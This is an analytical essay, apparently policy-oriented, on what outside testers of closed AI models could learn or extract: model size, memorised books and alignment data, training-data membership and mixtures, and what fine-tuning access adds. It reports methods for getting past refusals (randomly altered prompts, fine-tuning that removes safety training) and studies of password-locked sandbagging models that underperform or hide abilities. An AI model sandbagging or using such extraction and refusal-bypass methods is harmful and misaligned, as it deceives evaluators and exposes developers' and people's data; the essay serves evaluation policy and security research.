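The true uncertainty is probably wider still. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reran the analysis after removing ambiguous and wrong questions and no longer rounding negative scores up to zero, which had favoured small models. The estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li's later version also removes flawed questions, but no longer penalises wrong answers. The critics thought the basic idea was sound, but took these large changes in the estimate as a sign of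 problems in the method and did not treat their own figure as the true size.

Refusals distort the results too. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.3 trillion weights when tested without extended thinking, but that the later Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion. Li attributes the lower figure to Opus 4.8 refusing more often, and treats it as a lower bound. A version of the model without refusal training might answer more of the questions, and so could give a government tester a better estimate than a customer could get.

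*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measured memory differently, by asking models for the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize more of these texts. The test took 123,000 short prompts per model. For 19 open models that use all their weights for every token, it estimated size to within a factor of two. For mixture-of-experts models, it gave only a minimum size, between 11% and 86% of the true size.

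| Model | Li's estimate (90% range) | Nikolić's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion (tested without thinking) |

The two sets of results are compatible mainly because both are so imprecise. They rank the models differently. Li's estimate is higher for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 4.6, but Nikolić's minimum for GPT-4.1 is just over a quarter of the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

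Both researchers used services open to ordinary customers. Epoch AI timed how long GPT-5.6 and Claude models take to start answering as prompts get longer, which also requires no special access. A government tester would therefore learn little more than a customer could about the size of a model already on sale. With an unreleased model, the same tests could show whether it is much larger than the developer's earlier models.

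### What a rival gains from knowing

Knowing the width alone is of little use. It doesn't reveal the number of layers, the training method or the data, and a developer can choose a sensible width by testing smaller models. Chinese companies have already published models with a trillion weights or more, so they already have experience designing models at this scale. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences even from learning the whole layer, though they thought it might make other attacks on the model easier.

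An attacker who knows the space in which a model's scores lie can calculate a full list of scores from a small part of it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would reduce the number of queries needed for a full list from 25,000 to 800. Full lists let a student model train on the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, but 800 queries for each token of training text is still far too many for distillation on a useful scale.

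The total number of weights would be more valuable. As Nikolić points out, an outsider who doesn't know a model's size cannot tell whether it is better because it is bigger or because of better data and training methods. If a Chinese laboratory short of chips learned that a leading American model was no larger than its own, it would have reason to work on data and training instead of scale. The number would also help competitors estimate what the model costs to run and how much profit its developer makes.

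Current estimates of a model's size can't reliably show how much hardware it would need. A model with 1.5 trillion weights and one with 15 trillion would need very different amounts, and Li's range for GPT-5.5 includes both. Knowing a model's exact width helps only somewhat. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo, with a width of 4,096, used about 7 billion weights per token, because most known models of that width are about that size. If it was a mixture-of-experts model, it could have had many more weights in total.

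Full scores also have a legitimate use, which is to help a tester check whether the model a company sells is the one it tested. The space that a model's scores occupy works as a signature, and Finlayson and colleagues could use it to tell apart successive training versions of the same small model. If the signatures of the tested and sold models matched, their last layers would be the same, although the developer could still have changed other layers. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as further training before release. A host willing to reveal the model's width could provide a few thousand lists of scores on random prompts for this check, and those scores would be of little use for distillation.

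## Inferring what a model was trained on

Developers of closed models usually keep their training data secret too. A tester might try to recover passages word for word, find out whether the developer trained the model on a particular document, or estimate how much of the data came from each language or type of source. These aims need different kinds of access.

| What the tester wants to learn | What the tester needs | What a rival could gain |
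|---|---|---|
| Passages of the training text | Text outputs | Mostly text that is already public, occasionally something private |
| Whether the developer used a given document | Logprobs for that document, and other models to compare with | Little about one document, possibly more about a large collection |
| The proportions of languages and sources | The rules by which the model's software splits text into tokens | A rough guide to the developer's priorities |

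### Why models memorise some text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token of the training text more probable. A passage that appears once in the data affects the weights only slightly, but one that hundreds of websites have copied affects them hundreds of times. To reproduce a passage of n tokens exactly, the model has to produce the right token at every step, so the chance of success is

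P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of the right token given the ones before it. If every p is 90%, the model reproduces a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts. If every p is 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A modest gain on each token can therefore make a passage easy to recover. Earlier studies found that recovery rises with both repetition in the data and the size of the model, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

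How much text a tester can recover also depends on what the tester already has. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A passage is "discoverably" memorised if the model completes it correctly when given its real opening. It is "extractably" memorised if someone without the training data can find any prompt that produces it. Many models discoverably memorise roughly 1% of their training data, but a rival usually doesn't have the openings of a developer's private documents.

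### Recovering text from closed models

Nasr and colleagues also showed that a closed chat model could leak its training data. When they gave ChatGPT ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to passages copied from the web. They then found an odd instruction that made it write text resembling web pages instead of conversational replies. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

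In one study, researchers counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of public web data. Recent news articles, apart from quotations, never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with older data, so a chance match of 50 was very unlikely. But this check can confirm memorisation only of text that the researchers already have. If a model writes a convincing internal memo, a rival cannot easily tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

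Nasr and colleagues' 2023 trick worked on no other commercial model they tested, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. Two years later, a simpler approach worked on several companies' models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked.

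They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
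| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These rates are much higher than they would be for a typical book. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, and still most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking of the companies. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model could continue it.

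GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. Refusals slow recovery but don't remove the text from the weights. A tester using a model with its safeguards off might therefore recover more than a customer could, unless the host removes only the filters for biology and hacking and leaves on any that block copyrighted text.

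A rival has little use for the recovered books, which it can buy. The developer could lose more from copyright lawsuits than from a rival having the books. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two American copyright cases, the judges found that the plaintiffs had not shown compelling evidence that a model reproduced their works. A foreign tester who found such evidence could publish it.

### Recovering post-training data

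After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason and refuse dangerous requests, which is called post-training. This often uses examples that the developer wrote, bought or generated with other models, so a competitor can't collect them from the web.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered large amounts of alignment data. Chat software puts special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers usually first appear in post-training. The researchers gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then wrote both a question and an answer, and these often closely resembled real training examples.

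Few of the outputs matched the training data word for word. The researchers therefore compared meanings, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. One generated multiple-choice mathematics question differed from the original mainly in its incorrect answer options. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for meaning but only 0.699 for matching characters, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for a near-copy. The researchers estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data. They chose their cut-off of 0.95 for meaning by judgement, after reading samples, so the exact amount recovered is uncertain.

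They then trained a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with a version trained on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74% | 78% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 21% | 17% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The researchers trained a model on 57,000 mathematics problems, extracted the same number of new problems from it, and trained a second copy of the base model on those. The second model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

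These training results don't depend entirely on memorisation. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs is distilling the teacher, even if the teacher invented every example. Google's Gemini 2.5 also filtered the extracted data in both experiments, which may have improved the data. Barbero and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that ordinary distillation partly reuses the teacher's own training data. A rival that only wants a better student doesn't need to know which examples the teacher memorised.

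Barbero and colleagues' method doesn't carry over directly to closed models, because a commercial service adds the markers itself and the customer can't leave the user's turn for the model to write. They think an attacker might be able to imitate the markers' effect, but did not try it. A host can keep this barrier by running the chat software itself. Letting testers control the whole input, including the markers, would give them what the published attack needs.

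A closed model has leaked at least one post-training document, however. In late 2025, Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5, noticed it producing fragments of a text about its own character. He had several copies of the model reconstruct the whole document together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Amanda Askell called the result "pretty faithful" to the original and confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude on the document.

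Weiss needed only text outputs, but only Askell's confirmation settled how accurate the result was. The leak also soon lost its value as a secret. Anthropic published the full document, which is over 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

### Testing whether the developer used a document

A membership test tries to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Most versions start from how well the model predicts the document. For a text x of n tokens, the average loss is

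ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well, perhaps because it had trained on it. But a children's rhyme or a standard legal notice would also have a low loss, whether or not the developer used the particular copy being tested.

Researchers judge a test by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of training documents that the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%. If a rival checks 10,000 documents and the developer trained on 100 of them, the test flags 30 of those and 990 others, so only about 3% of the flagged documents were in the training data.

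A stricter threshold would lower both rates. To compare tests across all thresholds, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random outside one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Several early studies of language models reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of them compared documents from before the model's training cut-off with newer ones. The newer documents discussed different events and used different words, so a test could tell the two groups apart without detecting membership. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, many of these tests did little better than guessing.

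Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether a much stronger test would work. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on web text. Each model saw a random half of the documents, so for any document they had some models that had trained on it and some that had not. They could then calculate

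Λ(x) = p(ℓ | trained on x) / p(ℓ | not trained on x)

where ℓ is the loss of the model under attack. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model trained on the document. This corrects for texts that are easy to predict anyway, because those have a low loss in both groups.

The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and only 0.553 for the largest one. Using 256 comparison models instead of 128 barely helped. Repeating the training data had a larger effect. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

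Such a test would be very hard to run on a leading closed model. The tester would need the loss on a document they chose, and many comparison models trained in a similar way. A laboratory that could train 128 comparable models would have little need to study someone else's. Many customers can't even get logprobs. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service returns none and that OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-5, although OpenAI's chat documentation lists the 20 highest for each token.

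Testing a whole collection of documents is more promising. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that large models trained on a lot of data in few passes retain only a faint trace of each document, so newer tests combine the traces of many. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.55 means that training documents score about 0.178 standard deviations higher on average than outside documents. That difference is far too small to identify one document, but the average score of 1,000 independent training documents would be about 5.6 standard errors (0.178 × √1,000) above the average for outside documents.

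The tester would still need a comparison group that differs from the collection only in whether the developer trained on it. An honest evaluator has good reason to want such a test, since a model that has trained on the evaluation's questions may get misleadingly high scores. The host could instead search its own training data for the questions, but then the tester would have to trust the result.

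### Estimating the mixture of sources

A tester who cannot identify individual documents may still be able to estimate the proportions of English, Chinese, computer code and other material in the training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate these proportions from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a body of text. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, they become the token "th". The finished tokenizer contains every merge in order, and the order depends on how common each pair was. Suppose samples of English and code contain three pairs at these made-up rates.

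| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 6 |
| Two spaces | 2 | 40 |
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 34 |

Let α be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, that pair must have been at least as common as "th":

2(1 − α) + 40α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 6α

This gives α ≥ 45%. If the tokenizer merged "th" next, ahead of the semicolon and line break, then 30(1 − α) + 6α ≥ 34α, so α ≤ 52%. Together, the two merges put the share of code between 45% and 52%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and Hayase and colleagues used a standard optimisation method to find the proportions that best fit them.

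They tested this on tokenizers they had trained themselves. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and a little over one point for mixtures of five types of English text, such as books and academic papers. For commercial tokenizers, they estimated that code made up 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that languages other than English made up 39% of the data for GPT-4o's. Claude's tokenizer also appeared to have been trained mostly on code.

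Those figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so we can't infer anything about Meta's own data from them. Hayase and colleagues therefore based their estimate for Llama 3 on the remaining 27,744 merges.

A tester doesn't get the tokenizer's merge rules from model outputs, even with full logprobs. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, and anyone can then analyze the merge rules without querying the model. If a company keeps its tokenizer private, the host can count tokens for the tester without handing over the file.

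Text outputs alone allow a much cruder estimate. The passages that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT overlapped more with some public web collections than with others, and the size of the collections didn't fully explain the difference. The overlap suggested which collections ChatGPT's training data most resembled, but gave no proportions.

### What a rival developer would want

A rival would gain very little from extracting public web text, because any large laboratory can collect it. Nasr and colleagues thought ChatGPT might have memorised about a gigabyte of the public text they could check. For comparison, OLMo 2's initial training data takes up 22.4 terabytes, more than 20,000 times as much.

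The data proportions would be more useful, since finding a good mixture takes many expensive experiments. But leading Chinese laboratories already run such experiments, and a tokenizer may be older than the model that uses it. I expect its merge rules would more often confirm what a competent competitor already suspects than reveal something new.

Post-training data is worth more, especially when it covers a skill that the rival's own models lack. Even so, recovered examples don't show which model generated them, how the developer filtered them or which attempts failed. Someone who recovered all 1,000 of the s1 examples, for instance, would still have to guess how Muennighoff and colleagues selected them. A developer's method for making synthetic data is safest when it exists only as code and instructions that never enter the training data. Anthropic's document leaked because the company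 had trained Claude on the document itself.

A rival with the training examples could still train its own model on them, but it could do much the same with the model's ordinary answers. For closed models, the harm from losing the examples therefore mostly overlaps with the harm from distillation, and limiting the amount and kind of output reduces both.

American testers can already control the markers and read every logprob for the many Chinese models whose weights are public. Barbero and colleagues prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with its markers and got what looked like post-training examples, but had no training data to check the output against.

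### Models trained on secret material

The risk is different when the training data contains secrets, because a single recovered sentence can do serious damage. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) concerns passwords and access keys that programmers accidentally leave in public code. The researchers recovered masked credentials from three deployed models that they could only query. The paper also notes that memorised credentials are hard to distinguish from invented ones. A rival intelligence service might find this easier, because it could compare the model's answers with what it already knows.

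Military models may soon contain far more sensitive material. The Pentagon is discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data such as surveillance reports, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until now, such models have only processed classified documents while answering questions, which doesn't add the documents' contents to their weights.

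No foreign tester should query a model trained on such data. A specialised collection may be small enough for a developer to train on it several times, which would make its contents easier to recover. Refusals offer limited protection, as GPT-4.1's did for books, and a tester who can fine-tune the model might be able to remove them. A cap on tokens also does little to protect a secret that is one sentence long.

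The Pentagon's plan would combine the classified data with a separate copy of the model in a secure data centre. If the companies keep the copies apart, a rival could test the general version without risk to the classified data. The host would have to make sure that no one had trained the general version on the military version's outputs, since a model can learn secrets from another model's answers as well as from the original documents.

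Private companies face a smaller version of this problem with licensed databases and customers' conversations. A developer that has trained a model on such material should search the model's outputs for it before a foreign test. The developer can compare the outputs with the original text, so it can recognise a leak that an outside tester would have to guess at.

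## What fine-tuning access adds to the risk

Evaluators have good reason to want fine-tuning access, because training a model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. But it also worsens the losses described so far, especially of memorised text. How much it adds to the risk depends largely on whether the tester or the developer does the training.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

The tester uploads a file of examples, each usually a prompt and the answer the model should give. The developer's software trains a private copy of the model to make those answers more likely, then lets the tester query the copy but doesn't give them its weights.

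A full copy of a large model for every customer would be expensive, so many services train a small add-on instead. A common kind, called LoRA, leaves each original matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

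Training on model answers is called supervised fine-tuning. Some services also offer reinforcement learning, with tasks and a scoring rule that the tester supplies.

Customers can already fine-tune some closed models. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-4o, and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For such models, a tester's fine-tuning access adds little to what a rival could buy. American testers can already fine-tune Chinese models with public weights on their own computers, so a reciprocal right to fine-tune would again favour China.

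### The case for letting evaluators train the model

Queries can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every prompt. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes this argument for deeper access. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but a little further training can bring them back. Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for these dormant abilities. It also shows what others could do with the model if its weights leaked or the developer opened fine-tuning to the public.

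For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that plain queries were enough for many current evaluations, though evaluators would prefer to fine-tune the model first. They recommended that developers offer at least supervised fine-tuning. Partly because of the risk of distillation, they would limit this access to researchers whom developers trust enough, a condition that a rival government's testers would struggle to meet.

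The best evidence on what fine-tuning access adds concerns sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than the model can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two without the password. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal values, it classified only one of the five models correctly. In a second round, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

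That is still a poor result, but training on a single worked solution from the right test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team missed one of them, Oak, because it ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use software tools. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on a set of hacking problems by about 35 percentage points.

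Oak underperformed only on hacking, and training it on other subjects did not improve its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing, which makes them "helpful-only", did not help either. A tester who suspects sandbagging on hacking tasks therefore needs to train the model on hacking examples.

A gain after training does not prove that the model was hiding something. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so the training apparently did more than remove the sandbagging. One of the honest models also gained 10 points on a science test after training. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with artificial locks may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the case that a model is safe becomes stronger if reinforcement learning fails to bring out a dangerous ability, but a model that recognises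 the purpose of the training might conceal the ability.

(Evaluators have another method that changes a model's internal values while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that it worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice tests of eleven locked models. But the tester would need access to those internal values, which a host has even more reason to withhold from a rival.)

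### How much training changes the scores

OpenAI fine-tuned its model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before it published the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. The released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. On a test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, where refusals were not the main obstacle, even the fine-tuned version fell well short of experts.

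Much of the largest gain thus came from removing refusals, which a host can do by supplying a helpful-only model. The type of training also matters. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for hacking and found it minimally effective, so they used reinforcement learning, with a budget they describe as realistic for an attacker willing to spend millions of dollars on computing. A tester who can only upload data to a basic fine-tuning service could easily underestimate what such an attacker could achieve.

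*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently, and that automated graders judge such answers unreliably. Its conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety could change with the choice of benchmark or grader, so two governments comparing results would have to agree on both.

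### Weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, according to research that Casper and colleagues review. A tester with fine-tuning access may therefore be able to turn the ordinary model into something close to a safeguards-off model, and collect answers for distillation that the developer meant to block. If the host has already supplied a safeguards-off model, fine-tuning access adds little further risk. Refusals are also only a partial barrier to distillation. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that even a safeguarded model's harmless answers can pass on some harmful ability to a model trained on them.

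The host cannot rely on screening the uploaded examples, because harmful fine-tuning can escape a provider's data checks. Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks on individual examples are fundamentally limited.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and a version the evaluator had trained specifically for hacking might be even more useful.

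### Easier recovery of memorised text

Fine-tuning can undo the alignment that keeps a chat model from reproducing its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work on ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models on 1,000 examples to continue a piece of text instead of replying to it. The experiment cost $3 on GPT-3.5 and $30 on GPT-4. They gave each model 1,000 random five-token openings from Wikipedia and counted the outputs that contained at least 50 tokens in a row from known web data.

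| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 replies with memorised text | GPT-4 replies with memorised text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 documents from a public collection | 10.2% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 passages already recovered from ChatGPT | 23.7% | 20.5% |

The count excluded text from the fine-tuning examples, so the models were reproducing text from earlier training. Unlike the 2023 trick, fine-tuning also worked on GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues tried to recover particular documents by supplying the beginning of each. The fine-tuned model produced the next 50 tokens correctly for more than 75% of the passages they already knew GPT-3.5 had memorised. It did so for 4% of excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data.

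Those experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and recovered as much as 85–90% of some of those books. Unlike the prompts in Ahmed and colleagues' study, these prompts contained no passages from the books.

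The headline figure makes the recovery sound more complete than it usually was, because it combines 100 attempts at each passage and counts every match of five words or more. After training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced on average 49% of the books by other authors. Only 5.6% of that matched text, or roughly 3% of an average book, came from runs of more than 50 words. The share was much higher for a few books, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of that length. Before fine-tuning, the longest run it copied from any of the 81 test books was 26 words.

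Training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels recovered about as much text as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written stories recovered very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores the model's access to text it had already stored. A developer that plans to offer fine-tuning should therefore not rely on refusals to protect licensed or private documents.

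A limit on the number of fine-tuning examples might make text recovery harder while still allowing the sandbagging check. The check needed only one example, while the text-recovery experiments used a thousand documents or whole novels. But a small limit can't be relied on to preserve refusals. In earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples broke a model's safety training.

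### Loss values and the last layer

Fine-tuning services often report the training loss so that the customer can see whether the model is learning. For a single example, this is the average loss that a membership test uses. A loss of 2 means the model gave a typical token of the answer a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

An ordinary service that offers logprobs returns them only for text the model writes. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI once returned them for the customer's own text too but has removed that option. A fine-tuning service that reports the loss for each example partly restores it, because the tester chooses the text. The tester gets this loss even if the host withholds all logprobs.

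As with membership tests, the training loss is weak evidence about any one document but more useful as an average over a large collection. It is a poor way to find the model's width, because an example with a one-token answer would reveal only one of the millions of scores needed, and the weights would change during training. A host can avoid most of the leak by reporting one rounded average for the whole training run, which still lets the tester see whether the training worked.

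A tester who also has enough access to recover the model's last layer might compare that layer before and after fine-tuning. An unchanged layer would suggest that the service trains only other parts of the model. Carlini and colleagues mention this as a possible way to learn how a developer's fine-tuning works, but they did not try it. Bucknall and Trager, who want developers to tell researchers how their fine-tuning works, think this information may not be very sensitive because it need not reveal anything about the underlying model.

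### Who does the training

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of deep access with safeguards such as nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and staff screening. Those measures suit a private evaluator, which a company can sue or stop working with. A foreign government is much harder to hold to an agreement. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) proposed a framework for secure outside access, but it covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement.

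The developer can avoid most of the losses by doing the training itself. The tester specifies the examples, the training method and the tests, and the developer returns only the scores.

| | Tester trains and queries freely | Developer trains and returns scores |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can conclude | What the model did after the tester's best attempt at training | That the model can do at least as well as the reported score, if the report is honest |
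| Main doubt about a low score | The tester may have trained it badly | The developer may have trained it badly or held back |
| What the host must trust the tester with | Transcripts, recovered text and a possibly more dangerous model | The scores |
| What the tester must trust the developer with | Its training examples and test questions | Its examples, questions and marking scheme, and the honesty of the result |

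OpenAI's work on gpt-oss resembles the developer-run arrangement, although OpenAI wrote the specification itself. It kept the fine-tuned versions private and published their scores. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" danger level. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run some of the biology tests, but readers still have to trust that OpenAI trained the model as hard as it could. OpenAI had a reason to prefer low scores because it wanted to release the model.

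High scores from a developer are more convincing, because few companies want to report that their model is dangerous. Low scores are hard to interpret even if the developer is honest. Good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months to find, as Casper and colleagues point out, and instructions that work on one model may fail on another. They describe a proposal that would help, in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. A published Chinese or American model could serve as the mock. Both governments could train it to the same specification and check that their scores agree before the developer applies the specification to its closed model.

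The tester can also include made-up facts among the examples and ask about them in the test. If the model answers correctly, the developer must have trained it on at least part of the file. This does not prove that the developer put the same effort into the dangerous examples.

The developer could reduce the doubt further by letting the tester's staff watch the training at its premises. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms for auditors who need full access, and compare this arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. For fine-tuning, the visitors could choose the settings, see the model's answers and rerun a failed attempt, but take home only the scores. They would still learn something from reading the answers, but far less than they could from saved transcripts.

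The tester takes a risk under every version. Test questions already reveal some of what its government knows, but a training example also reveals the solution. A government might reasonably refuse to hand a foreign company its best examples of a cyberattack, and would then have to test with weaker ones.

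## Setting and enforcing the terms of access

A host should first decide what question the test must answer, then choose the least access that can answer it, and only then set the query allowance. Negotiations should not open with a number of runs, because the right number depends on the question. Once the allowance is set, the host can decide what testers may take home, how to monitor them and what happens after a breach.

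### Fixing the question and the number of runs

"How dangerous is this model?" is too vague to plan a test around. "Can it take over a simulated company network without help?" is better, and a single success is enough to answer yes. Answering no takes many failures. If the model fails all n attempts at a task, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 34 straight failures the upper limit is about 8%, and it takes 299 to bring it down to 1%.

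An average score needs far fewer repeats. If a suite has T tasks and runs each one r times, the standard error of the average is

√((B + W/r) / T)

where B is the variation in success rates between tasks and W is the variation between runs of the same task. Take the earlier example of 2,000 tasks with ten runs each, and assume that the model succeeds in 35% of runs and that two-thirds of the variation lies between tasks. The standard error is then 0.89 percentage points. With only two runs per task, it rises to 0.97.

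So a host could cut the allowance from 20,000 runs to 4,000 and barely affect the average score. The cut would protect the model less than it seems to, because repeated solutions are also of little use to someone trying to copy the model. At the same success rate, 4,000 runs would yield about 1,400 successful transcripts, compared with 2,700 from the full 20,000 runs after discarding most of the repeats.

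The evaluator and the copier both want a variety of tasks, so the host gains most by removing subjects that the evaluation doesn't need. A test of hacking ability doesn't require 500 ordinary software problems, which are the ones a commercial laboratory would most like to train on.

### Choosing the least access that answers it

| Limit | Loss it reduces | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No logprobs or logit bias | The model's width and last layer, and tests for particular training documents | The tester must repeat questions to estimate probabilities, and cannot check the model's signature |
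| Summarised reasoning traces | Distillation of the model's working | Lucky guesses, and signs that the model suspects a test, are harder to spot |
| Capped runs | Distillation | Rare successes go unnoticed |
| Scores without transcripts | Nearly all distillation and text recovery | The tester cannot find broken tasks or marking errors |
| Supervised on-site sessions | Bulk copying of transcripts | Reading is slow, few specialists can attend, and the host sees how they work |
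| Deletion terms | Later reuse, if the tester complies | Nobody can re-mark old runs |

Withholding logprobs and the logit bias setting hinders testers the least of these limits, since few tests of dangerous abilities use either. Showing testers only a summary of the model's reasoning hinders them more, and the evidence on how much it protects the host is mixed.

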